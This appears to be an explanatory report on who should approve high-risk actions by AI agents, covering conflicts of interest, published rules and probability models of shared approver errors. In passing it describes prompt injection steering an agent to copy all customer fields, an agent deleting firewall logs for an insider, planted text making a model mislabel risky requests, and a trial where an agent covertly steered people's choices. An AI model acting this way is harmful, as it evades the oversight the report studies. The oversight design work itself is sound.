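# Who should approve high-risk actions by AI agents: choosing human approvers and handling their conflicts of interest

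## What an approver of an agent's action is asked to judge

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, takes actions as well as answering questions. It calls other programs to read files, query databases, send messages or change settings, then uses the results to choose its next step. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) refer to each call as a tool invocation. They place the decision about authority at this point, when a plan turns into an effect on another system.

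Organisations that run AI agents often let harmless actions through and hold dangerous ones until a person consents. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found such a step in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. The *approver* is the person whose consent the agent needs. The *requester* is the person or team on whose behalf the agent proposes to act, usually whoever launched it. A *high-risk action* is one that is hard to undo or damaging if wrong, such as a deletion, a payment, a change of access rights or a change to a live system. The choice of approver depends first on what that person has to decide.

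### From request to yes, no or silence

Someone has to sort an agent's actions before they reach an approver, because people cannot review them all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer chains of actions, and approvers who see too many requests start approving them by reflex. In an arrangement described in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), rules block some actions and allow low-risk ones, and a person reviews the rest. The sorting depends on how easily someone could undo the action and how much damage it could do. Surapani and colleagues would require the owner's renewed approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments.

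When the agent proposes an action on the list, the software around it pauses the run. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a toolkit that saves the state of the work so that the agent can resume after the decision. The approver may see little about the action. The sample program in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* prints the agent's name, the tool and the values the agent would pass to it, then waits for a yes or a no. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* describes an Amazon service that guards sensitive cloud operations in general. Its approvers see who made the request, the operation, the time, the account and region, and any comment from the requester.

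Surapani and colleagues argue that a prompt asking only "Allow this action?" doesn't show approvers what authority they are granting. They would also show the approver the kinds of data involved, the limits of what the requester delegated, and the sources that influenced the request. The sources matter because an outsider can plant instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user.

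Approvals vary in how much they cover. LangChain's toolkit lets the approver edit the action before it runs. OpenAI's lets the approver approve a tool for the rest of the run, and so consent to actions nobody has seen yet. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, is stricter, limiting an approval to one exact effect, never a goal. In its worked example, the approval expires after 15 minutes, or sooner if anything the approver reviewed has changed.

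If the approver refuses, the action does not run. Both toolkits return the refusal to the agent, along with any reason the approver gave, and the agent may then try another way to reach the same goal. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company-wide control of agents, a refusal ends the operation instead.

Systems differ in how they handle an approver who doesn't respond. LangChain's toolkit leaves the request pending. AWS counts non-responses as rejections, and the request fails if the session expires without enough approvals. The UPA design lets the organisation choose between ending the operation and holding it. None of them treats silence as consent, and the Texas slides warn against doing so. An absent approver can still do harm, because leaving a request waiting close to a deadline has the same effect as refusing it, and colleagues will look for someone quicker.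 AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) introduced test requests to find teams that have stopped responding because members left, someone picked the wrong approvers, or the approvers lost interest. AWS classes an approver as inactive after two or more sessions without a response.

### Four questions inside one answer

The Texas slides describe four checks on each request: whether the software can interpret it, whether the objects it names exist, whether this agent may request this effect, and whether a human accepted exactly this effect. Code can settle the first three. The fourth establishes that a person said yes, but not what that person considered. Approving responsibly depends on other judgements, which require different kinds of knowledge.

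| Question | What the approver must know | Who usually knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the action permitted? | Access rights, company policy, contracts, privacy law | Owner of the affected system; security; for contracts, a manager or lawyer |
| Is it technically sound? | How the systems fit together, what depends on them, how to reverse the change | Operations; the engineers who built the system; its owner |
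| Is it secure? | How an attacker could use the change, what data would leave, what the agent had read | Security |
| Does the organisation want it? | The purpose, the competing priorities, the risk the organisation accepts | Launcher, for the immediate task; manager or system owner, for the organisation |

These assignments follow from what each job consists of, and in a small company one person may fill several rows.

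Software can answer part of the first question. AWS checks that the requester has the necessary access rights before it opens an approval session and again before the operation runs. But having access rights does not mean that a contract allows the action or that the approver was entitled to approve it. Salesforce has connected Nvidia's agent software to the chat service Slack, so a team member can grant an agent more permissions from a chat window. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this click changes what the agent can reach but does not show whether the team member had the authority to grant that access.

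The last question in the table causes the most confusion, because "want" can refer to two parties. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, has a user or an organisational owner confirm that the action fits the true intent, the risk preference and the business context, but the two may disagree. Wang and colleagues argue that only people can supply the truth about their own goals. That is a good reason to ask the launcher, but it doesn't qualify the launcher to judge what the company wants, let alone what someone else would accept being done to their database.

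Asking the person who launched the agent works best when that person also bears the consequences. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing in which the agent asks its own user to approve proposed actions. It can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but always needs approval to edit files elsewhere in the user's home directory. A mistake there mostly harms the user's own work. In a company, the action more often affects a system that someone else runs. A manager over both the user and the person who runs the system knows the priorities but may be unable to read a network rule. An outsider, such as an auditor or a consultant, has less at stake in the project but would need time to learn the systems before giving a useful opinion.

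### A request two days before a launch

Suppose a company sells a household budgeting app and will launch a paid version in two days. One of its engineers has assigned an agent to connect the app to a new supplier that will text customers their payment reminders. The agent finds that the company's network blocks the supplier, so it requests approval for two actions, opening a network route from the customer database to the supplier's servers and copying the customer records across.

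Sending the records is riskier than opening the route, because an operator can close the route again in a minute but nobody can reliably call back records that another company has received. LangChain's toolkit requires a separate decision for each paused call, but if the company's own software bundles the two, one approval covers both.

The engineer who launched the agent knows what the reminders are for and which format the supplier expects, and would notice at once if the agent had picked the supplier's test server by mistake. But the engineer might not notice that the records include birth dates, which no text message needs. Approving the action keeps the launch on time and earns the engineer some credit. If the records leak, people will find out later, and others will have to do much of the cleanup.

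An operations engineer, who keeps the live systems running, reads the same request and sees that the new route alters a table the payment service also uses. The copy would run on the live database at the busiest hour, and the request includes no step for undoing anything. This engineer gains little from the launch and will be called if the change breaks something at night, but may still feel pressure to approve because the launching engineer sits at the next desk and has already asked twice.

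A security analyst is struck most by the route, which opens to the supplier's whole range of addresses and has no end date. The analyst also notices the birth dates, and traces the instruction to copy "all fields" to a setup page that the agent had read on the supplier's website. The analyst has a personal stake in refusing, because a leak would count heavily against them and a late launch hardly at all. This is also a bias, and a needless refusal harms the organization even if the effects are felt in another department.

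None of the three can say whether the contract lets the company hand over these records, or whether the company would rather launch without reminders. The head of product, who also set the launch date, decides the second question.

### Rules about who may say yes

*Separation of duties* is the rule that whoever proposes or carries out an action may not also approve it. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives the example that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An engineer who launches an agent and then approves the route it proposes breaks this rule, because the agent is acting for the engineer and they don't represent separate interests. The breach is easy to miss because a human reviewing a machine's proposal looks like a check by a second party.

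*Dual authorisation* requires two different people to consent before an action goes ahead. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* presents it as a defence against insiders and suggests that organisations consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The number of approvers on a settings page can be misleading. North Pole Security's software, for example, automatically counts the requester as the first approver, so a setting of two requires only one other person.

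The people entitled to approve a given class of action form an *approval pool*, and a *mixed pool* draws them from several functions, such as security, operations and engineering. A mixed pool does not guarantee that any particular function takes part in each decision. Suppose the budgeting company's pool has two people from each of those functions, and any two may approve. Six of the 15 possible pairs include nobody from security. The first two people to approve settle the matter, because a system like AWS's runs the operation as soon as it has enough approvals, without waiting for the other approvers. One person from engineering and one from operations could release the customer records before anyone from security had opened the message.

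A *role quorum* requires one approval from each named function, including security. The request has to wait for the slowest function, so one person on holiday can hold up a launch.

### Why an approver gets it wrong

An approver can wrongly approve an action because they lack knowledge, attention or independence, and these failures all look the same in the log. The operations engineer may study the request for half an hour, reschedule the copy for a quiet hour and approve it without knowing what the company promised customers about their birth dates. More time would not have prevented this mistake, but a different approver or a request that listed the data to be copied might have.

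The security analyst does know, but this may be the thirtieth request of the day, and it looks like the other twenty-nine. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough, makes a careless approval more likely. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour. The participants were choosing among options rather than deciding whether to release a risky action, and some would have picked the same option unaided. The figure is consistent with the agent's proposal having a strong influence, but it does not measure that influence.

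The launching engineer may notice that the route is too wide but approve it anyway because narrowing it would take a day. This is a *conflict of interest*, a stake in the outcome, whether pay, deadline, career, equity or loyalty, that could bias even an honest approver's judgement. All three employees are also *insider approvers*, people who work for or depend on the organisation whose action they judge, so drawing approvers from more functions does not remove their shared interest in the company's success. The usual remedy for a personal stake is *recusal*, the approver's withdrawal from the decision. If recused, the engineer, who understands the supplier best, would lose their vote but could still explain the request to those who decide.

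*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* suggests testing staff by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with real ones and counting how many of the flawed ones they override. A poor score would show that approvers miss things, but not why. Talking to them afterwards could help to tell whether they lacked knowledge or rushed. A lack of independence is harder to detect with this test, because a planted request puts no pressure on the approver unless the tester attaches a believable deadline.

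Two approvers can also miss the same bad actions, so a second approval adds less than it seems to. This is called *correlated error*. Two engineers who both trust the supplier's setup page will both approve "all fields". An engineer and a security analyst may do the same, despite their different training, if they rely on the same misleading summary or report to the same head of product.

### What there is to go on

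There is little direct evidence about the people who approve agents' actions. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 systems and 59 academic papers and found remarkably little attention to the limits of the people who do the configuring and approving. They ran no user studies themselves. Anyone choosing approvers today therefore has to rely on evidence from other fields.

Rules and official guidance record what an authority requires or advises, which may not work. Theory can be used to calculate how much a second approver adds, given an assumption about how much the two approvers' errors overlap. Experiments on second checkers, mixed groups and conflicts of interest measure what people do, but usually in tasks other than approving an agent's action. Field observation shows how approvers work in real conditions, including interruptions, but seldom isolates a cause. Case reports and fraud records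 can show how a particular failure happened, but are a poor guide to how often such failures happen. Much of this evidence comes from payments, medicine, software and aviation, and needs care when applied to agents. For example, an agent can reword a refused request and resubmit it within seconds, whereas a colleague usually needs a while to prepare another.

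## Rules and guidance on who may approve

Published rules for AI agents specify when a person must approve an action much more precisely than they specify who that person should be. The EU's AI Act is law, but the relevant articles do not apply yet. NIST's controls are a catalogue of security measures that organisations select from and adapt. Singapore's framework and the joint guidance from five countries' cyber agencies are advice, and the Stripe and AWS manuals explain how to use those companies' products. All of these sources reflect judgements about what is sensible, so none can settle whether one way of choosing approvers catches more bad actions than another.

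### A human, but which one

The cyber agencies of Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners, jointly wrote the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in 2026. *Careful adoption* advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. For agents that go beyond such tasks, it says a person should approve any action where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the organisation's network). Both actions in the budgeting company's request would need approval under this advice. It also says that the system's designers or operators, and never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

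The agencies call for more reviewers as the stakes rise, but most of the extra reviewers are software. Several agents must agree on an action of moderate stakes, and a high-stakes action needs a human's approval as well. The agencies warn that one compromised agent can exploit such consensus mechanisms, so agreement among agents is a weak substitute for another person. They also apply separation of duties to the agents, dividing work between roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". This stops one hijacked agent from doing everything alone, but it doesn't separate the person who launched the agents from the person who approves their actions.

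The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to assign responsibility for errors clearly, but they do not set out what qualifies or disqualifies an approver. Their example of a malicious insider shows the gap. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch on every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it does both and destroys the evidence. The agencies would require a human to review and approve any request to delete logs. But if the software sends the request back to whoever typed the prompt, the insider will approve it.

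### Competence, training and authority

The EU's AI Act is more specific about who the overseer should be. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and must support them. One person may not have both competence and authority. A junior engineer at the budgeting company might understand the network route but be unable to block it, because the head of product would overrule the refusal. The head of product has the authority but may not be able to read a routing table. The Act lets the organisation decide how to arrange its staff to meet the requirement.

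The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the supplier's matching duties. The supplier must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias. The last requirement is modest, since an approver can know about the bias and still fall into it. The article does not require anyone to test for the bias.

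These duties cover fewer agents than their wording suggests. The Act uses "high-risk" to describe whole systems, classified by their intended use or by the regulated product they belong to, but any agent with enough access can take a high-risk action. For example, copying customer records to a texting supplier would not by itself make the budgeting company's agent a high-risk system. Oversight is also broader than approval, since someone who watches a system and can stop it may count as an overseer without approving any action in advance.

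According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, most systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

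The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, asks organisations to ensure that approvers have the domain expertise to evaluate what the agent does. It gives the example of people who "vibe code" (describe software in ordinary language and let an agent write it), who may lack the engineering skill to judge the result. In many cases, this counts against choosing the person who launched an agent as its approver, because people often give agents work they cannot do themselves.

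IMDA would also train approvers to recognise common failures, such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. It warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its action. This warning is in some tension with AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, which includes the agent's reasoning in every review request, along with a description of the action, an assessment of its impact and a history of the run. An approver can follow both by treating the reasoning as the agent's argument for the action and checking it against the history.

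In IMDA's case studies, the approver is usually someone close to the work. At X0PA, which sells recruitment software, recruiters and hiring managers decide whom to shortlist and select. They are first trained on several topics, including candidates whose unusual careers the agents may misread. At PwC Singapore, subject specialists and other users approve the text that agents draft for internal reports, and a separate technology risk team advises on controls. Tencent's engineers approve commands from their own coding agent, and the more complex commands come with a plain-language explanation.

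People close to the work know more about it, but in Tencent's setup the person who launches the agent also approves its actions. The user or the organisation can loosen the default permissions for a project, so an engineer in a hurry may be able to reduce the number of actions that need approval and then approve the rest. IMDA recommends stricter settings for projects that touch sensitive data or live systems, but only through Tencent's example. IMDA's section on human accountability does not require the approver and the requester to be different people.

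IMDA suggests checking whether approvers are still paying attention by tracking how often they reject or modify an agent's action (the override rate) and how long they take. A low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and quick answers may be a sign of fatigue. The override rate is hard to interpret alone. Suppose the budgeting company's agents make 1,000 requests, of which 10 deserve refusal. An approver who refuses exactly those 10 has an override rate of 1%, but so does a careless approver who refuses 10 at random and, on average, catches 1% of the requests that deserve refusal.

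IMDA also suggests looking for approvers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm, because something may have compromised their oversight. But if five approvers accept every request and a security analyst refuses one in ten, the analyst is the outlier and may still be right, so someone has to re-examine the requests to find out.

### One approver or two

The AI Act's oversight article requires at least two people to check a system's output in one situation, when the system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on a camera feed. The organisation may not act on the match until they have each separately verified and confirmed it. Both need the competence, training and authority that the Act requires of other overseers. A second person who merely countersigns the first one's conclusion has not verified the match. The two people could still have the same training,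 sit in the same office and answer to the same manager.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, according to the European Commission's text. Police and border forces are obvious users of remote identification, so this exception could remove the second check where a false match would do serious harm.

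NIST's dual authorisation control, AC-3(2), applies to the commands or other actions an organisation lists, according to G5 Cybersecurity's copy of *NIST SP 800-53*. Both approvers must be authorised, but this does not establish that they understand the action or have no stake in it.

Rotating the duty, as NIST suggests, can leave approvals to less competent people. If only one operations engineer at the budgeting company understands the table that the payment service uses, rotation will regularly assign the approval to someone who doesn't. A company could train a second engineer before it starts rotating, or rotate only the approver whose knowledge is easier to replace. NIST also asks organisations to consider the risk of waiting for two people when public safety requires an immediate response. Waiting is also risky when an agent is trying to cut off a database during an attack, because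 the delay gives the attacker more time.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* ties the number of approvers to the risk. An agent may read data without approval but needs one reviewer for a low-risk change. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, though one reviewer may still be enough. The organisation's policy may instead require several reviewers, or approval through a separate channel so that an attacker who controls the first channel cannot approve the action.

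AWS's advice on tiers is looser. It lets low-risk, reversible actions proceed without review, and medium-risk actions as long as the operator knows about them. A reversible edit to a customer's address might need one reviewer under one AWS page and none under the other. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final classification, because text planted by an attacker could cause a language model to label a dangerous request as low-risk, so that no one reviews it.

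### Whether an agent and its launcher are two parties

Requiring two approvers does little to stop a dishonest requester who is one of them. NIST's control on separation of duties, AC-5, addresses this problem in general terms. As reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, it requires an organisation to identify and document the duties it will separate, and to define access rights that support the separation. The aim is to prevent anyone from abusing their authority without an accomplice. In NIST's example, security staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit of those rights. For AI agents, this suggests that whoever grants an agent its permissions should not also control the record of approvals.

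The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* notes that breaches of separation of duties can span several systems, so an organisation has to look at all of them together. For example, an engineer may have no right to approve changes in the cloud account but have that right in the payment service. An agent working for that engineer in both systems could prepare an action in one and get the engineer's approval in the other.

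The payments company Stripe has had to decide whether an agent counts as a separate party in its approval rules. Its *Set up two-party approvals* describes rules that hold a sensitive action until a designated reviewer approves it. An administrator chooses the reviewers by name or role, and one reviewer's approval completes the action. The two parties are the requester and one reviewer, and users cannot approve their own requests.

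Stripe lets administrators tag an API key, the secret code a program uses to access an account, as belonging to an agent. By default, an agent using such a key needs approval for refunds, subscription cancellations, payouts, currency conversions, and outbound payments and transfers. If an account has only one user, the administrator can save a two-party approval rule only if it applies to these agent keys. Stripe allows this because it considers the key an actor independent of the administrator. The same person can therefore launch an agent and approve the refund it requests under what Stripe calls two-party approval.

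There is a good case for Stripe's choice. An agent can do things that the person who launched it never intended, either by mistake or because an outsider planted instructions in something it read. If a fraudulent email persuades the agent to send a refund to a stranger, the administrator has a strong reason to refuse, since the money would come from their own business. The separate key also lets the software recognise and pause the agent's requests while the administrator's own go through. The Five Eyes agencies similarly advise developers to give every agent its own cryptographic identity. A sole trader has no colleague to ask, so without this rule they would in practice have to either block the agent or let it move money unsupervised.

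However, the administrator chose the agent's task and may have written its instructions. If the administrator typed the wrong customer's name, the request will contain the name they expect to see. If the administrator wants to make an improper refund, the agent will not object, and the "second party" who approves it will be the person who wanted it. Stripe's label also doesn't fit NIST's wording, because dual authorisation requires two individuals and a key is not an individual. IMDA likewise treats the agent as a delegate, whose permissions should not exceed those of the person who authorised it.

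The weakness matters little on a one-person account, because the administrator could have made the refund directly, but it would matter more in a larger company. Suppose the budgeting company requires a colleague's approval for refunds above $1,000, and a support manager wants to send $4,000 to a friend. If the manager requests the refund, someone else has to approve it. The manager could instead give the task to an agent whose reviewers include everyone with the manager's role. If the company's system treats the agent as independent of the person who gave it the task, as Stripe does on a single-user account, the manager can approve the refund, and the record will appear to show two parties.

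The person who launches an agent can stop it from taking actions they don't want, but they are not an independent approver. Asking them offers no protection against an action they want but should not take. A company with more than one employee can get independent approval by naming reviewers who do not launch agents, or by having its software exclude the launcher from approving that agent's actions. The second option requires a record of who launched each agent, which a key shared by a whole team may not provide.

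A company can also make this choice through a technical decision. AWS recommends one way of pausing an agent when the end user is also the approver, and another for workflows with separate reviewer roles. It presents the first as the option for interactive work and the second as the option for work that can wait. A developer who picks the interactive version because it is easier to build also decides that people will approve the actions of agents they launched themselves, perhaps without anyone in security having discussed it.

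### When the chosen approver does not answer

A carefully chosen approver may be away when a request arrives. AWS recommends a time limit for each request, after which the software may notify a secondary reviewer, escalate to management or fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. IMDA recommends denying the action when approvers are unreachable. At Stripe, a request expires if nobody approves it within 14 days. A limit that long would give the budgeting company, which is two days from launch, plenty of time to look for a more willing approver.

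Escalating a request may send it to a less suitable approver. If the security analyst does not answer, the request might go to the head of product, who set the launch date and cannot assess the network route. A requester who knows the analyst's holidays could time the request to reach the head of product. Sending the request to a second security analyst instead would keep the expertise and avoid the head of product's stake in the launch. AWS wants the organisation to log each reviewer's identity, reasons and time of decision, which would at least let an auditor notice if difficult requests kept reaching the same substitute.

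How reviewers hear about a request also affects who answers it. Stripe emails only the reviewers whom the administrator has listed by name, not those who qualify through a role, such as all analysts. If a company names two engineers and adds the security team by role, the engineers will usually see the request first, even though the company might believe it has a mixed pool.

AWS describes standing approvals, in which a reviewer accepts a pattern of operation once and the agent then repeats it without asking. That reviewer is in effect the approver of each later action, even if the job or the system has changed since. AWS would limit each standing approval to a specific command, set of values or resource, and let the organisation revoke it. For higher-risk operations, it would either rule out standing approvals or require fresh confirmation at set intervals.

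### A board with an outsider on it

US law has much more detailed rules about who may approve medical research on human subjects. A Food and Drug Administration rule (21 CFR 56.107) requires the ethics boards that review such research to have at least five members of varied backgrounds, including one whose main concerns are scientific and one whose main concerns are nonscientific. At least one member must have no other connection with the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may not take part in its review, except to provide information that the board requests.

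The rule makes recusal compulsory, which directly addresses the conflicts of interest that the agent guidance leaves unresolved. It also adds an outsider, who at the budgeting company could represent the customers. Customers bear some of the risk if their birth dates leak, but the company's pool of approvers doesn't include them.

An ethics board would be far too slow for most agent requests, since an agent can make dozens in a morning. The membership rule also governs who sits on the board, so it does not by itself ensure that the outside member is present for every vote. A company could still have a mixed group with an outside member decide which functions must approve each class of action and who must recuse themselves. Individual approvers would then apply those decisions to each request.

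The table compares the documents on five tests. "None" means the provisions discussed here set no requirement, although other laws or company policies may.

| Document | Competence | Separation from requester | Number | Mix of functions | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | None for approvers | Between agents only | A human, plus agreement among agents for high stakes | None | None |
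| IMDA, section on human accountability | Domain expertise and training | None | None | None | None; audits look for unusual approvers |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | None | Two for remote biometric identification, with exceptions | None | None |
| NIST, AC-5 and AC-3(2) | Authorisation only | Yes, for duties the organisation identifies | Two, for actions the organisation lists | None for approvers | Rotation suggested against collusion |
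| Stripe | None; administrator chooses reviewers | Yes between users; an agent's key counts as separate from a sole administrator | One reviewer besides the requester | None | Ban on approving one's own request |
| AWS, guidance on agents | None; reviewers must receive enough context | Optional | One or more, by risk policy | None | None |
| US rule for research ethics boards | Experience and expertise across the board | Members with a conflicting interest stand aside | At least five members | Scientific and non-scientific members, and one outsider | Recusal, except to give information |

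## Theory: what a second approver adds when errors are shared

The rules on approvals set the number of approvers but don't show how much protection each extra one adds. We can estimate this using probability theory and assumed error rates. The rates in these examples are illustrative, so the results are more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting how many bad actions a real company would release.

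An approver can err by approving a bad action (a miss) or by refusing a sound one (a wrongful refusal). When an action needs two approvals, either approver can stop it, so a bad action gets through only if both miss it.

### Two approvers who miss equally often

Suppose each of two approvers has a chance p = 0.2 of missing a bad action. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is p × p, or 0.04, so the second approver catches 80% of the bad actions that the first one misses.

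The correlation, ρ, measures how far their errors overlap. To derive its effect, score each approver 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The average score is p and its variance is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two approvers' scores gives 1 only when both miss, so the average of that product is the chance of a joint miss. The covariance of the scores is this chance minus p², and the correlation is the covariance divided by p(1 − p). Rearranging gives:

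chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each approver errs with probability p = 0.2, the probability that both err is 0.04 when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0, and 0.12 when ρ is 0.5. When ρ is 1, it is 0.20, the same as with one approver, so the second adds nothing.

Copying can produce such a correlation. If the second approver copies the first one's answer in half of all cases and judges the rest independently, ρ is exactly 0.5. At the budgeting company, if an operations engineer did this after seeing a colleague's approval, the pair would miss 12% of bad actions instead of 4%, though the log would show two names in both cases.

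The correlation can also be negative if the approvers tend to miss different actions. If two approvers each miss 20% of bad actions, but never the same ones, their misses have a correlation of −0.25 and their joint miss rate is zero.

### A mistake that reaches everyone

Approvers may also share a misleading source. Let c be the chance that such a source, for example the agent's summary of its request, misleads every approver at once. Let p now be the chance that an approver misses a bad action when this has not happened. With n approvers, the chance that all of them miss is:

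c + (1 − c)pⁿ

Suppose a shared error makes all approvers miss 5% of bad actions (c = 0.05), and each approver independently misses 20% of the rest (p = 0.2). One approver then misses 24% of bad actions, two miss 8.8%, three miss 5.8% and five miss 5.03%. Adding approvers reduces pⁿ but not c, so the miss rate can't fall below 5%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about layers of authorisation, which may fail together if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption.

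The correlation between any two approvers in this example is only about 0.17, which looks harmless and does not reveal the floor. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, questioned whether a single correlation coefficient could describe shared errors, since the chance of a shared error probably varies from case to case.

A company can lower c by giving approvers separate sources of information. For example, the security analyst could read the list of columns in the customer database while the operations engineer reads the agent's summary. Whether this lowers the miss rate more than adding another approver depends on how many there are already. With two approvers, halving c cuts the miss rate from 8.8% to 6.4%, while adding a third cuts it to 5.8%. With three, halving c cuts it from 5.8% to 3.3%, while adding a fourth cuts it only to 5.2%.

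### Why independent people miss the same actions

Even without copying or a misleading source, people tend to miss the same actions because some actions are harder to judge than others. Eckhardt and Lee worked this out for software, where engineers hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would rarely fail on the same input. They imagined choosing programmers at random from everyone who might write the program. For each input, they considered the share of those programmers whose version would fail on it. Later researchers called this share the *difficulty* of the input.

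If an input has difficulty θ, two independently chosen versions both fail on it with probability θ². Averaging over all inputs gives:

chance that both fail = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The probability that both versions fail together is at least the product of their failure rates, because a variance cannot be negative. It equals the product only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

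They compared this to tossing two coins whose odds depend on the conditions of the toss. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other 60%. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time rather than 25%, because they share the condition even though neither coin influences the other.

The model also applies to approvals if we replace programs with approvers and inputs with bad actions. When one approver misses a bad action, the action was probably hard to judge, so the next approver is more likely than usual to miss it too. The common-cause formula is the special case in which a share c of bad actions has difficulty 1 and the rest have difficulty p.

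The effect can be large. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) gave a small invented example in which one version of a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but in the example both fail on 0.37%, so the second version prevents only about a third of the failures. They also noted that the theory supports having staff with diverse expertise review a project's requirements, which is much closer to approving an agent's action than writing a program is.

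### Choosing approvers who find different things difficult

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. An input that is difficult for a team using method A may be easier for a team using method B, so each method has its own difficulty for each input. The formula becomes:

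chance that both fail = (average difficulty for A × average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when the inputs that are hard for one team tend to be easy for the other, and the two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Two approvers from different fields may have this advantage. Suppose half of the bad actions at the budgeting company are security flaws, such as a network route that is too wide, and half are operational hazards, such as a copy that overloads the live database. Suppose also that a specialist misses 10% of the bad actions in their own field and 50% of those in the other.

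| Approvers | Security flaws missed | Operational hazards missed | All bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One security analyst | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Two security analysts | 1% | 25% | 13% |
| One analyst and one operations engineer | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If errors were independent, any two of these people would both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%, of hazards. Two analysts do worse because they struggle with the same hazards, which adds a variance of 0.04. The mixed pair does better because each is strong where the other is weak, which gives a covariance of −0.04.

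This result assumes that specialists are much better in their own field. If each missed 30% of both kinds, the mixed pair would miss 9%, the same as any other pair. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real software application. Differences in what approvers catch are better evidence that they miss different things than differences in their job titles.

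A test of AI-written software gives another reason to measure the overlap. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) compared 48 versions of a program, each written with a different combination of agent software, language model and programming language. The versions produced 429 coincident failures, while about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), which concerns groups of validators that check agents' work, recommends measuring how much of the group's voting weight falls on the same wrong answer rather than relying on labels such as a different provider or prompt.

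A company could measure the overlap by planting bad requests and counting how many both approvers miss, but it would need a lot of them. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must handle about 4,600 demands without failing before anyone can be 99% confident that it fails on no more than one in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, two approvers would have to review about 90 planted requests without a joint miss before the company could be 99% confident that they jointly miss no more than 5%. The planted requests would also have to resemble real bad requests.

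The second approver's competence matters, as well as how their errors differ from the first approver's. If the analyst's partner were a salesperson who missed 90% of both security flaws and operational hazards, the pair would miss 27% of problems overall, compared with 13% for two analysts. But someone with a worse overall record than a second analyst can still be the better partner. An operations engineer who misses 70% of security flaws and 20% of operational hazards misses 45% overall, while an analyst misses 30%. Yet the analyst and the engineer together miss only 8.5%.

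Spreading approvals evenly across functions helps when a company needs more approvals than it has functions. Littlewood and Miller proved this for systems that fail only when every version fails, provided that the methods used to develop the versions are otherwise equally good. A company that wants five approvals from three functions would then do better with two, two and one than with three, one and one.

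### The rule matters more than the pool

Approvers with complementary strengths help only if the approval rule has them review the same action. Suppose the budgeting company has a large approval pool, half from security and half from operations. The table shows how these approvers perform under different rules. The third column assumes that 10% of bad actions are of a kind that every approver misses 90% of the time. The last column assumes that each approver wrongly refuses 5% of sound actions, independently of the others.

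| Rule | Bad actions missed | Bad actions missed with a shared blind spot | Sound actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 30% | 36% | 5% |
| Two members, picked at random, must approve | 9% | 16.2% | 9.75% |
| Role quorum, one from each function | 5% | 12.6% | 9.75% |
| Either function may approve after the other refuses | 55% | 59.4% | 0.25% |

Mixing the pool doesn't change the miss rate if a company requires only one approval. The request still goes to either a security analyst or an operations engineer, who misses 30% on average. Requiring approval from any two members lowers the rate to 9%, which is the average of 13% for the half of random pairs that share a function and 5% for the half that are mixed.

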